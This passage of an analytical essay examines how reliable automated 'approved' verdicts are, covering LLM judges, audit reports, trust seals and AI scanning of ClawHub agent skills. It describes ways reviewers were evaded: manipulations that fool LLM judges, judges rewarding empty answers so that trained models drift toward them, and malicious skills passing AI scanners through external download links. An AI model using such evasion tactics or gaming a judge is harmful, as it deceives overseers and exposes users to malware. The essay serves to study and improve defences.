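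This was a single answer, so it gives no success rate. The erratic scores are still a problem because whoever submits the answer sees them and can keep trying until one is high enough. Someone who later sees only the final 8 can't know about the 1. The researchers reported their findings to Alibaba's team.

### Older figures and wider reviews

Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 works on LLM judges and kept 45, nine of which concern attacks that target judges or use them. They admitted unpublished papers only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. Reputation is a crude measure of quality, so this rule may have excluded good recent work by less established researchers.

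Their summary of Li and colleagues comes from an earlier version of that study, which covered 12 models and reported shifts of up to 40 percentage points from prompt wording. The revised version covers 13 models, including GPT-5, and reports larger shifts. Under one attack, Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate rose from 6.7% with the plain prompt to 73.3% with the Google Vertex prompt.

Other results in the review come from models that developers have long since replaced. In one study, attacks succeeded 27–44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 50–68% of the time against open models. A committee of seven judges with different architectures reduced the success rate to 10–19%. This is the study's most useful finding, and it may still hold for newer models. A submission that misleads one model does not necessarily mislead the others, but an operator has to pay for seven verdicts instead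 of one.

The review also includes a kind of test missing from Gabani's survey of content moderation. Researchers tried to get unsafe text past ten AI safety judges. Detection fell by 12% on average, but one judge's detection rate dropped from 71.9% to 3.5%, so a platform using that judge would have learned little from the average.

### Judging one's own AI system

AI developers use LLM judges to compare models, filter training data and decide which answers to reward during training. In one study in the review, judges that were supposed to reward correct answers accepted responses that contained no solution up to 80% of the time. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a model can drift towards empty answers without any outsider exploiting the flaw, and its score from the same judge will go up.

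A developer can also influence the result through the rubric. Ding and colleagues, whose work the review describes, edited rubrics so that a judge still did well on a standard test, but its accuracy elsewhere fell by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals, so finding a rubric sensible on reading it doesn't establish that it works. The only real check is to compare the judge's verdicts with trusted human ones on the kind of material the claim is about.

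Academic developers already report AI judges' scores for their own systems. Baek and colleagues trained a model to recognise AI-written student code and explain its conclusion. An AI judge gave the explanations 4.90 out of 5, while people gave them 4.24. Both scores are good, but if the paper had reported only the judge's, the explanations would have looked nearly perfect.

The choice of judge can also favour a system. Ji and colleagues tested ten systems that write programs for making 3D models, and used GPT-4o to judge how the results looked. One of the ten used GPT-4o as a critic to suggest improvements before the final version. That system may well have been better, since the critic also helped it avoid programs that crashed. But because GPT-4o was both critic and judge, the appearance scores cannot separate real improvement from a closer fit to what GPT-4o tends to rate highly.

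Models also tend to prefer their own output. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a simple precaution for comparisons with several judges, which is to leave a model off the panel when its own work is under review. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it does not help if the developer tried several panels and published the most flattering result. An outside evaluator would therefore want to rerun the judge on new material.

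### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. Its best-known product is for SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant examines how a company protects data. Large buyers often demand one before they buy software. According to Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, Delve's website advertised AI agents that would capture screenshots, draft the reports and check its customers' evidence.

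In March 2026, anonymous former customers accused the company of fabricating compliance. Their account, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), draws on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of clients' reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. That alone proves little, because many companies use similar software and templates are common in this business.

The auditors' conclusions are harder to explain. The leak included 259 Type II reports, which are supposed to record how well a company's security measures worked over a period. All 259 stated, with the same word missing, that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none. All 259 also reported no significant staff changes and no departing customers. Even if each company independently had a 99% chance of keeping every customer during the period, the chance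 of all 259 doing so would be only about 7%. Every report also said that the auditor could not test the company's cyber insurance because no incident had occurred, although an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by asking for the policy.

DeepDelver also found draft reports that already contained the tests and the final conclusion, although the client had not yet described its business or supplied a signature. If the auditors signed such drafts without doing the work, the reports were worthless as independent evidence, even if the companies were secure.

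Delve calls the claims false and misleading. It says that it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports, and that independent, licensed firms examine the evidence and issue the reports. The accusation is that Delve wrote the conclusions and other firms signed them, so Delve's statement that it does not sign reports does not contradict it. Delve's chief executive described the leaked documents as drafts. Comparing those drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether the auditors tested anything or changed any conclusions.

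The accusers were unhappy customers, so they are not neutral. They admit that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when software gave a buyer false answers. These admissions reflect badly on their conduct but make their account more believable, since they gain nothing by confessing.

DeepDelver alleges that people and templates fabricated the reports, and describes the product as having almost no AI in it, so this is not a case of somebody fooling an AI judge. The one AI tool with a clear role answered security questionnaires from potential buyers. It used the policies to answer about 70% of the questions for DeepDelver's company, so its answers described tests that had never taken place. Nobody had to trick the tool, because it treated the company's claims about itself as facts.

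### What has happened since

The AICPA, the professional body that sets the standards for SOC 2 audits, says on its ethics page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice doesn't name the vendor or give any findings. The AICPA can take action against its own members and refer unlicensed auditors to state regulators.

The accounting profession has also tightened its checks. Accounting firms review one another's work, and the AICPA has told reviewers to watch for problems at firms that produce many SOC 2 reports, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. CertPro, a compliance company, reports that the guidance calls for tests adapted to each client, and that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of these reviews from 1 June 2026.

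Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, cut ties with it in April, according to Wemoral, which sells whistleblowing software and treats the allegations as proven. At least one lawsuit names Delve as a defendant. ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reported that it concerns a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, and that it also names Berrie AI, whose compliance Delve had reportedly certified. Wemoral says a class action was filed against Delve on 21 April. Hausfeld, a law firm, describes a class action over the Mercor breach on its *Mercor Data Breach* page. That case was filed on the same day in the same federal court, so the two may be one case. None of these accounts reports a ruling that Delve fabricated anything.

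Delve has offered its customers free repeat audits and security tests. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* adds that the company removed audit firms that did not meet its standards. Removing them was sensible whether or not the allegations are true, but it does not show how many reports those firms had already signed.

### Buyers who never opened the report

A SOC 2 report describes particular security measures, the tests an auditor carried out and the results. Many buyers check only that the report exists. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that demand the document, feel reassured when it arrives and move on. DeepDelver's company found that quite a few large customers ticked a box without ever looking at its report.

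Other customers asked to see the security test or the latest risk assessment. The company could not answer honestly without endangering the sale, and it lost several deals while trying to do the missing work. These buyers discovered the problem by asking for evidence that a real audit would have produced, which required no special expertise in detecting fraud.

A careful reader of one report could have noticed that its conclusion about insurance did not mention whether the company was insured, but could not have learned that hundreds of other reports contained the same conclusions. An AI judge given a single report would have had the same limitation, and might well have given it a good score for being complete and professionally written. DeepDelver found the repetition with a plain text search once it had all the reports in one place.

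A false report can also harm companies that had no part in writing it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable. DeepDelver's company paid $6,000 for SOC 2, a second certification and a security test, after Delve had first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 alone. A buyer who had known that price might have wondered how many hours of an accountant's time it could cover.

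## What a benign verdict is worth as evidence

A buyer who accepts an audit report without opening it learns only that the company has one. How much that should reassure the buyer depends on how often a careless or dishonest company would get the same report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, lets us calculate how reassuring any benign verdict should be.

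### How far a pass should lower suspicion

Write P(pass | harmful) for the probability that a harmful item receives a benign verdict. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passed item is harmful is P(pass | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(pass). The probability that it is harmless has the same form, with "harmless" in place of "harmful". Dividing one by the other cancels P(pass) and leaves a rule about odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

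odds of harm after a pass = odds of harm before × P(pass | harmful) / P(pass | harmless)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. Its numerator is the miss rate, and its denominator is the share of harmless items that pass. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more reassuring a pass is. At 1, a pass carries no information, as with a reviewer that approves everything or one that rejects half of everything at random.

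In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 items are harmful and a reviewer passes 95% of the harmless ones.

| Invented case | Harmful items that pass (of 100) | Harmless items that pass (of 9,900) | Chance that a passed item is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items pass 10% of the time | 10 | 9,405 | 0.11% |
| The same, but their submitters get five independent tries | 41 | 9,405 | 0.43% |
| Manipulation gets 90% of harmful items through | 90 | 9,405 | 0.95% |

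An unreviewed item would have a 1% chance of being harmful. A pass cuts that chance by about nine-tenths in the first case and barely changes it in the last, but the relying party sees "approved" in all three.

All the percentages in the last column are small mostly because harmful items were rare to begin with. If 30% of the items were harmful, an item passed by the good reviewer in the first row would have a 4% chance of being harmful.

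### Unseen attempts

The 41 in the second row comes from assuming that each try has an independent 10% chance of success. All five then fail with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Real tries are correlated, which can help or hurt the attacker.

A 10% miss rate could also mean that one harmful item in ten always passes and the others never do, in which case resubmitting the same item would achieve nothing. Alexopoulos and colleagues found close to this pattern in repeat reviews of unchanged text, but rewriting the descriptions got nearly every change through. If a submitter learned enough from each rejection to raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, from 10% on the first try to 50% on the fifth, 85% of harmful items would get through by the fifth try.

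Leaderboards, which rank AI models by test score, have a similar problem. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of a model and released the best. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), picking the best of 20 variants inflated the score by about 50 points. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Identical variants would need no correction. Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover variants that a developer has adapted to feedback from the test, and a determined attacker would adapt to feedback.

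The relying party therefore needs to know how many tries there were and the result of each. Suppose every try is independent, for harmless items as well as harmful ones, and the submitter stops at the first pass. With the rates from the first row of the table, an item that passes on the first try has a 0.11% chance of being harmful. If it passes on the second, the chance is 1.9%, which is higher than with no review, and if it passes on the third, the chance is 26%. In practice the chance would rise less steeply, because a harmless item that sets off a false alarm once will often do so again. Still, an earlier rejection can easily outweigh a later approval, and a submitter who shows only the approval hides that rejection.

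Economists have studied the same incentive in credit ratings, where a company that wants to sell an investment can ask several agencies to rate it. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models an issuer that pays for ratings from honest agencies and decides which to publish. If investors know how many ratings the issuer bought, it has to publish all of them, because investors would assume the worst about any it kept back. If they don't know, they can't tell whether an unpublished rating exists, so the issuer can publish only the best one. Investors in the model allow for this and are right on average, but they still fund some bad projects. High fees discourage the practice, whereas an AI review may cost a few pence.

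Having more reviewers to choose from can make a benign verdict less reliable. In the model in Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, every rating agency is unbiased, yet the published ratings are too favourable, and competition between agencies increases the bias. The bias is greatest for complicated investments, because agencies' ratings of them differ most.

### Accuracy on ordinary submissions

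A miss rate is an average over the harmful items the tester happened to collect. If a reviewer catches all 90 crude attacks in a test set and misses all 10 attacks of a subtler kind, its miss rate is 10%. Once attackers learn which kind gets through, they submit only that kind, and the miss rate rises to 100% even though the reviewer has not changed.

A model's overall accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on the inputs an attacker would choose, as with the large scripts that Cloudflare's models mostly missed. An attacker who could choose to submit large files would care only about the miss rate for those. A published accuracy score is therefore closer to a best case for deliberate harm, though it is a fair guide to accidental harm, such as a programmer's mistake, because programmers don't select their mistakes for being hard to find.

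### Several reviewers with the same blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful items. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of harmful items. If they always miss the same items, the second reviewer adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured where LLM judges fall between these extremes. They asked judges to choose the better answer in pairs that already had trusted labels, then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same items. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, and the average correlation between them was 0.21. Ten judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 3.5 independent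 ones, according to a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), where n is the number of judges.

Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With that correlation, about 6% of harmful items would get past both of the invented reviewers above. The second reviewer would still help, but much less than the 1% figure suggests.

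Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. The leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialised decision models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine provided the equivalent of 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes.

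A low correlation is not enough reason to prefer a panel, though. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that it need not mean fewer shared errors, because their number also depends on how often each model errs. The small models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right about 66% of the time when they compared answers directly, with a correlation of 0.20. Two such judges would be wrong together on about 16% of pairs, against about 5% for two of the three leading models. Adding the small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but the three leading models from different companies still had the best majority vote on that dataset.

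How an operator combines the verdicts matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models erred, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Nobody can tell which lone dissenter is right in an exam, but a code reviewer that objects can point to a line for somebody to check, so an operator could investigate every objection instead of letting the majority overrule it. That would catch more harmful items but also raise more false alarms.

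None of these correlations was measured with an attacker involved. A submitter who can try an item on the whole panel beforehand will look for one that every judge misses. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors concentrated in a few judges can make majority votes less reliable even as the measured correlation falls, so an operator who monitors only the correlation could miss the problem.

### Who applies for a certificate

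The calculation so far assumes that every item goes through review. But certificates are often voluntary, and the people with most to hide may have most to gain from one. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it can cancel out the benefit of a good reviewer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of harmless submitters apply for a certificate and 50% of harmful ones do. The reviewer passes 95% of the harmless applicants and 10% of the harmful ones, as before. Then 4.75% of all harmless submitters get certificates, as do 5% of all harmful ones, so learning that a submitter has a certificate very slightly raises the probability that they are harmful.

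Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for this among websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, charged sites up to $7,999 a year to display a privacy seal and relied mainly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices. Edelman compared TRUSTe's member list from January 2006 with SiteAdvisor's ratings for about half a million of the most visited sites, as listed by a large internet provider. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address to count the resulting spam, and installed the site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware.

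| Sites | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

By these figures, TRUSTe's seal had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, so a visitor who saw it should have more than doubled their estimate of the odds that the site was untrustworthy. The association held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It was weaker but still held among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

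Edelman says that a certificate from BBBOnLine, a rival with stricter checks, has positive but limited value, but the evidence for that is thin. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate, and the difference could be due to chance. In the analysis limited to sites with downloads or forms, the published estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, though not statistically significant. The scheme was also small and slow, and it later closed to new applicants.

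Edelman suggests that worthless seals survive because some visitors are slow to stop trusting them, so later members can benefit from the reputation that respectable early members built. The membership would then get worse over time, and TRUSTe's apparently did. The untrustworthy share of its members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This trend is approximate because Edelman had only recent ratings and applied them to the old membership lists.

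### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when Edelman first circulated the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that all those that passed had to change something first. It also called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. It said that of four bad members Edelman had named, two had left the programme, one had been on the list because of a database error, and one would have to submit its software to a new scheme.

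Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two departed members had held its seal for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad all along. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, a conflict of interest the study discloses.

TRUSTe's point about SiteAdvisor is partly valid. Its privacy seal didn't limit software downloads or the number of emails a site sent, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The seal may have been accurate within its scope and still have misled visitors who took it as a sign of good conduct in general. The 12% failure rate is a weaker defence, because it doesn't show whether the rejected applicants were worse than the accepted ones. The changes TRUSTe required are better evidence that the programme did some good, since a site could improve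 and still be worse than average.

The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and its chief executive described the problems as isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The case means some seals rested on older evidence than visitors had reason to expect, though it doesn't confirm Edelman's percentages.

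### Audits of smart contracts

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023) studies a market in which a false sense of security is expensive. Smart contracts are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically. Their developers can hire a security firm to audit the code, but usually don't have to. The October 2025 draft covers 4,108 financial services built on these programs, 46% of which were audited before launch. It also covers more than 300 security breaches, with an average loss above $20 million.

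In the raw data, attackers broke into audited services more often than unaudited ones. The researchers attribute this to selection, because complicated services and those holding more money are more likely to seek an audit. This selection doesn't require dishonesty, unlike the kind Edelman suspected. When the researchers compared audited services with similar unaudited ones, they found no reliable difference in breaches. They also found none in a second test, based on an August 2022 FBI warning that urged investors to look for audits and so pushed some services to get one. But only about 200 services in the sample were breached, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

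The results for the leading auditors are more favourable but less certain. Two methods linked an audit by one of the three firms with the largest market share to fewer breaches, but another correction for selection found no such link. One of the favourable methods relies on the release of ChatGPT, after which services with public code became less likely to hire a leading auditor. If the published equation is read literally, this method's estimate of −1.71 means that the chance of a breach fell by 171 percentage points, which is impossible. ChatGPT may also have helped attackers study public code, in which case the method would wrongly attribute the extra breaches to the lack of a leading auditor. The researchers also found fewer breaches after services began paying outsiders to report flaws in the running system.

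Users seem to reward audits. Earlier research that Landsman and colleagues cite found that audit announcements raised the price of a service's tokens and that audited services attracted more deposits. Failures also do auditors little lasting harm. After a breach at a client, an auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, roughly a fifth of a leading firm's share, but the researchers detected no loss after six months. "Audited" can therefore remain a valuable label even when it is weak evidence of safety.

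### The case for a fallible check

A check can be worth running even when its benign verdicts are poor evidence. In the invented example, the reviewer with a 10% miss rate stops 90 of 100 harmful items. Under manipulation it still stops 10, though it also rejects 495 harmless ones. A rejection can also be informative. When the reviewer isn't manipulated, a rejection raises the chance that an item is harmful from 1% to about 15%, enough to justify a closer look.

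The share of harmful items may be only 1% because some attackers don't submit anything they expect the reviewer to catch, and removing the reviewer could bring them back. Those who do try have to spend time disguising the item, and each time they fail they may lose an account or expose their methods. Many attackers are also careless, like those who copied word for word a comment addressed to AI scanners, and an operator who finds such a comment once can search for it everywhere. A determined attacker may get past all this, but less determined ones could well cause most of the harm an operator faces.

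This argument is sound as long as people who rely on the verdict don't become less careful because of it. Suppose manipulation gets 90% of harmful items through, so the check removes one in ten. If an "approved" label makes people just over 11% more likely to use each harmful item that remains, the benefit is gone. If only 10% got through, people would have to become ten times as likely to use each one to cancel the benefit.

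## How a verdict is reused as a trust signal

People rarely see the analysis behind an "approved" label. ClawHub, the marketplace for add-ons to the OpenClaw agent, has published enough about its screening for an outsider to trace a verdict from the scanner to whoever acts on it. Each add-on, called a *skill*, is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. The agent reads the instructions when they are relevant to a task and carries them out with access to its user's files and accounts.

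Attackers noticed this early. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills in an audit of 2,857, and later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew.

### Automatic approval in February 2026

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive with a record of the publisher and earlier versions. ZIP archives store timestamps, so packing the same files twice can produce two different archives. ClawHub uses fixed timestamps and compression settings so that the same contents always produce the same archive. It then computes a *hash*, a string of characters that identifies the archive. Changing a single letter in any file changes the hash, so the hash ties a verdict to one exact set of files.

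Next, ClawHub looks for the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal already has an AI analysis of that archive, ClawHub receives it immediately; otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive. The analysis comes from Code Insight, a VirusTotal service that runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026). Code Insight reads SKILL.md and then the scripts and other files it mentions. It is meant to summarise what the skill does, regardless of what the skill claims to do. It checks whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, accesses sensitive data, uses the network, or contains instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour.

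ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the verdict is "benign". A "suspicious" skill stays available with a warning, while a "malicious" verdict blocks downloads. The result appears on the skill's page and in its version history, with a link to the full report. ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily. This can help even when the files haven't changed, because antivirus companies may later recognise something they missed.

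OpenClaw told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe" and warned that a virus database would not recognise a harmful instruction written in ordinary language. But it also listed "a signal of intent" among the benefits of scanning, meaning evidence that OpenClaw was investing in security. A badge gives users that impression even if the scan behind it was inaccurate.

### Clean files and harmful downloads

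VirusTotal gives an example of Code Insight catching a threat that antivirus software missed. A skill that claimed to provide Yahoo Finance data contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its instructions told users to download and run an external program that turned out to be malware. Code Insight identified the danger from the instructions alone. It had also judged 314 skills from the same publisher malicious.

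Within days, other skills got through using a similar approach. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills from two accounts. The skills posed as useful tools and told users to install another program first, linking to a convincing imitation of an OpenClaw website that supplied the malware. They scanned clean because their own files contained no malware.

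Those clean results were correct if the question was whether the archive contained malware. But Code Insight was supposed to detect instructions to download and run outside code, and by that standard they were misses. OpenSourceMalware does not explain why the model flagged such an instruction in one case but not in others.

The fake website was offline by 9 February. But when OpenClaw removed a malicious skill from the ClawHub marketplace, a copy stayed in its public backup on GitHub, according to OpenSourceMalware. Many people copied skills from the backup, so they could still get the removed skill.

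A clean scan can also go out of date without any change to the files. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR showed this with a harmless test skill that linked to a page whose content could change after the scan. Rescanning the files every day will not reveal such a change unless the scanner also follows the link.

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had left unblocked between February and May 2026. Two delivered software that steals data from Macs. ClawHub showed one as "Pass" and had no verdict on the other. The audit page of a third skill also showed passes, although one of its files was larger than many scanners will process. If the scanners had not read that file, the accurate result would have been "not assessed".

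The other two skills made money for their publishers. One steered financial advice towards links that earned a commission, and the other pooled users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to profit from a new token. An antivirus engine could correctly find no malware in either. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. The miss rate can't be calculated from these five cases because Unit 42 does not state how many skills it examined.

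The problem also occurs outside ClawHub. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that a harmful copy of a popular skill was still listed on another site, skills.sh, after passing three security scans.

### A second model issues the verdict

By the end of May 2026, ClawHub had stopped approving skills on one scanner's verdict. According to OpenClaw, three scanners examine each new version of a skill before it appears in the catalogue. OpenClaw's own static analysis searches the files for fixed patterns that suggest dangerous code. VirusTotal provides results from about 70 antivirus engines and from services that rate web addresses. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to assess the skill's instructions and the permissions it requests.

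An agent running on OpenAI's Codex then weighs these results along with the skill's origin and moderation history. OpenClaw calls this step ClawScan, and it ends in a verdict of "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious". "Suspicious" means users should review the skill before trusting it, though many such skills are legitimate.

ClawScan can overrule the scanners. Koc and colleagues published the results for 67,453 skills, using each skill's latest public version on 31 May. VirusTotal had flagged 5,225 of them, and ClawScan rated 1,847 of those clean. The table shows how often each scanner had flagged the skills in each group.

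| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the 206 skills in the malicious group, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. For 50 of the 206, no scanner had raised a flag, and ClawScan based its verdicts on other information, such as the skill's origin. A skill labelled malicious is not always dangerous to the person who installs it. One skill in this group openly helped automated browsers get past websites' defences against bots, and ClawHub could reasonably refuse to distribute it.

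### How little the scanners overlap

The three scanners mostly flagged different skills, although OpenClaw had assumed they would mostly flag the same ones. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills, flagged or not.

The scanners' different flag rates largely explain the 81.9% figure. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for static analysis, so the other two could not have matched most of its flags. Given those rates, at least 70.6% of the flagged skills would have had only one flag, however much the scanners agreed. If the scanners had flagged skills independently, the figure would have been about 87.5%. The actual figure is between these two values, somewhat closer to the one for independence.

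The same calculation for each pair of scanners shows where the disagreement is greatest.

| Scanners | Skills flagged by both | Expected by chance | Highest possible number |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 4,434 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 5,225 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 4,434 |

For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues divide the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged, and report that no pair exceeds 10.4%. But the highest possible value for static analysis and SkillSpector was only 13.5%, because SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 48.7% of all skills, so these two scanners agree more than the 10.4% figure suggests. The low overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis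 is more striking, because they flagged similar numbers of skills and could have agreed on nearly all of them.

All three scanners agreed more often than chance would predict. Independent scanners would have flagged about 167 skills in common, not 468.

### What disagreement cannot show about accuracy

Koc and colleagues attribute the low overlap to differences in what each scanner checks for. An antivirus engine recognises known malware, while SkillSpector may flag a skill that asks for more access than it needs. This explanation fits the differences between the suspicious and malicious groups. If each scanner is good at its own task, a marketplace that used only one would miss whole kinds of harm.

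But the overlap does not show whether any scanner is good at its task. Two scanners would seldom flag the same skill if they accurately detected different dangers, or if each flagged a few skills at random. A disagreement also does not prove that one scanner is wrong, because the scanners check for different things. SkillSpector can correctly report that a skill has wide access to a user's accounts while VirusTotal correctly reports that it contains no malware.

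To measure accuracy, researchers need skills whose true status they know, as in *AgentTrap*'s test. A list of the add-ons each scanner flagged would have shown that a language model and VirusTotal disagreed about 82 of them, but not that the model was right about 80 of those 82.

ClawScan's verdicts cannot fill this role. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them, and Koc and colleagues call the dataset "silver-standard" because its labels come from software, not human reviewers. The researchers left out of the first release the labels for skills that people had confirmed were malicious. They plan a later version in which people judge a sample of the disputed cases.

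The researchers also acknowledge a circularity. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawScan rated suspicious, but ClawScan's input included SkillSpector's findings. SkillSpector may usually have been right, the two language models may share the same biases, or ClawScan may have tended to follow SkillSpector's findings. Running ClawScan on the same skills with and without those findings would help separate these explanations.

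OpenClaw argues that the discrepancies show the need for a language model to act as judge. They show that someone or something has to weigh conflicting results, but they are not evidence that ClawScan weighs them well. The study's six authors all work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA, which built the systems under study. That is no reason to doubt their counts, but their view that the disagreement does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners needs an independent test.

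### What a badge leaves out

ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026) records a "benign" verdict for a skill called SecureClaw, along with the skill's version (2.2.0), the hash of the exact files, and the date and time of the result (30 April 2026 at 4:16 AM). It describes what the scripts do and concludes that the sensitive operations serve legitimate security purposes. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), a record for another skill from March, also includes the confidence level ("high") and the model that gave the verdict (GPT-5 mini).

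A publisher who copies only the word "benign" to a website leaves all of this out. If the publisher releases a new version the next day, ClawHub will scan it, but the word on the website will stay the same, and visitors cannot tell which version it describes.

The date matters because the reviewer changes too. GPT-5 mini issued the March verdict, while GPT-5.5 had issued nearly all the verdicts in the dataset by the end of May. The evidence may have changed again since then. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the system's open-source release in July, includes a configuration that it describes as matching ClawHub's own, which lists SkillSpector and static analysis but not VirusTotal. Two skills can therefore receive the same verdict after quite different reviews.

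Even a full record can be unclear about which model examined a skill. The record for SecureClaw lists the source of the analysis as "palm", which may just be a leftover label from PaLM, an older family of Google models.

It is also easy to lose track of the question a verdict answered. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a guide for ClawHub users, defines "Pass" as meaning that the audit found no visible issue above low risk. The audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested powers and contents are consistent. A powerful skill can pass if it discloses its powers and needs them for its stated purpose. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that uses an existing login to copy a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, and ClawScan rated it clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, since the score is meant to inform users of what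 they are accepting, not to accuse the publisher.

SkillSpector also reported possible data exfiltration, the transfer of data out of a user's control, in 1,196 clean skills (2.9% of them) and 996 suspicious ones (3.9%). The researchers describe this as slightly more common among clean skills, which is true of the count but not the rate, since there were far more clean skills. A "clean" verdict does not mean that a skill keeps all its user's data on the user's computer. ClawHub displays a separate risk level for this reason, but a one-word badge leaves it out.

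A badge doesn't show what evidence the reviewer lacked. ClawHub's audit covers the files in the release, but none of the three scanners fully observes what an agent does when it runs the skill. The 40 skills with harmful links also showed that material outside the release can matter more than the files in it.

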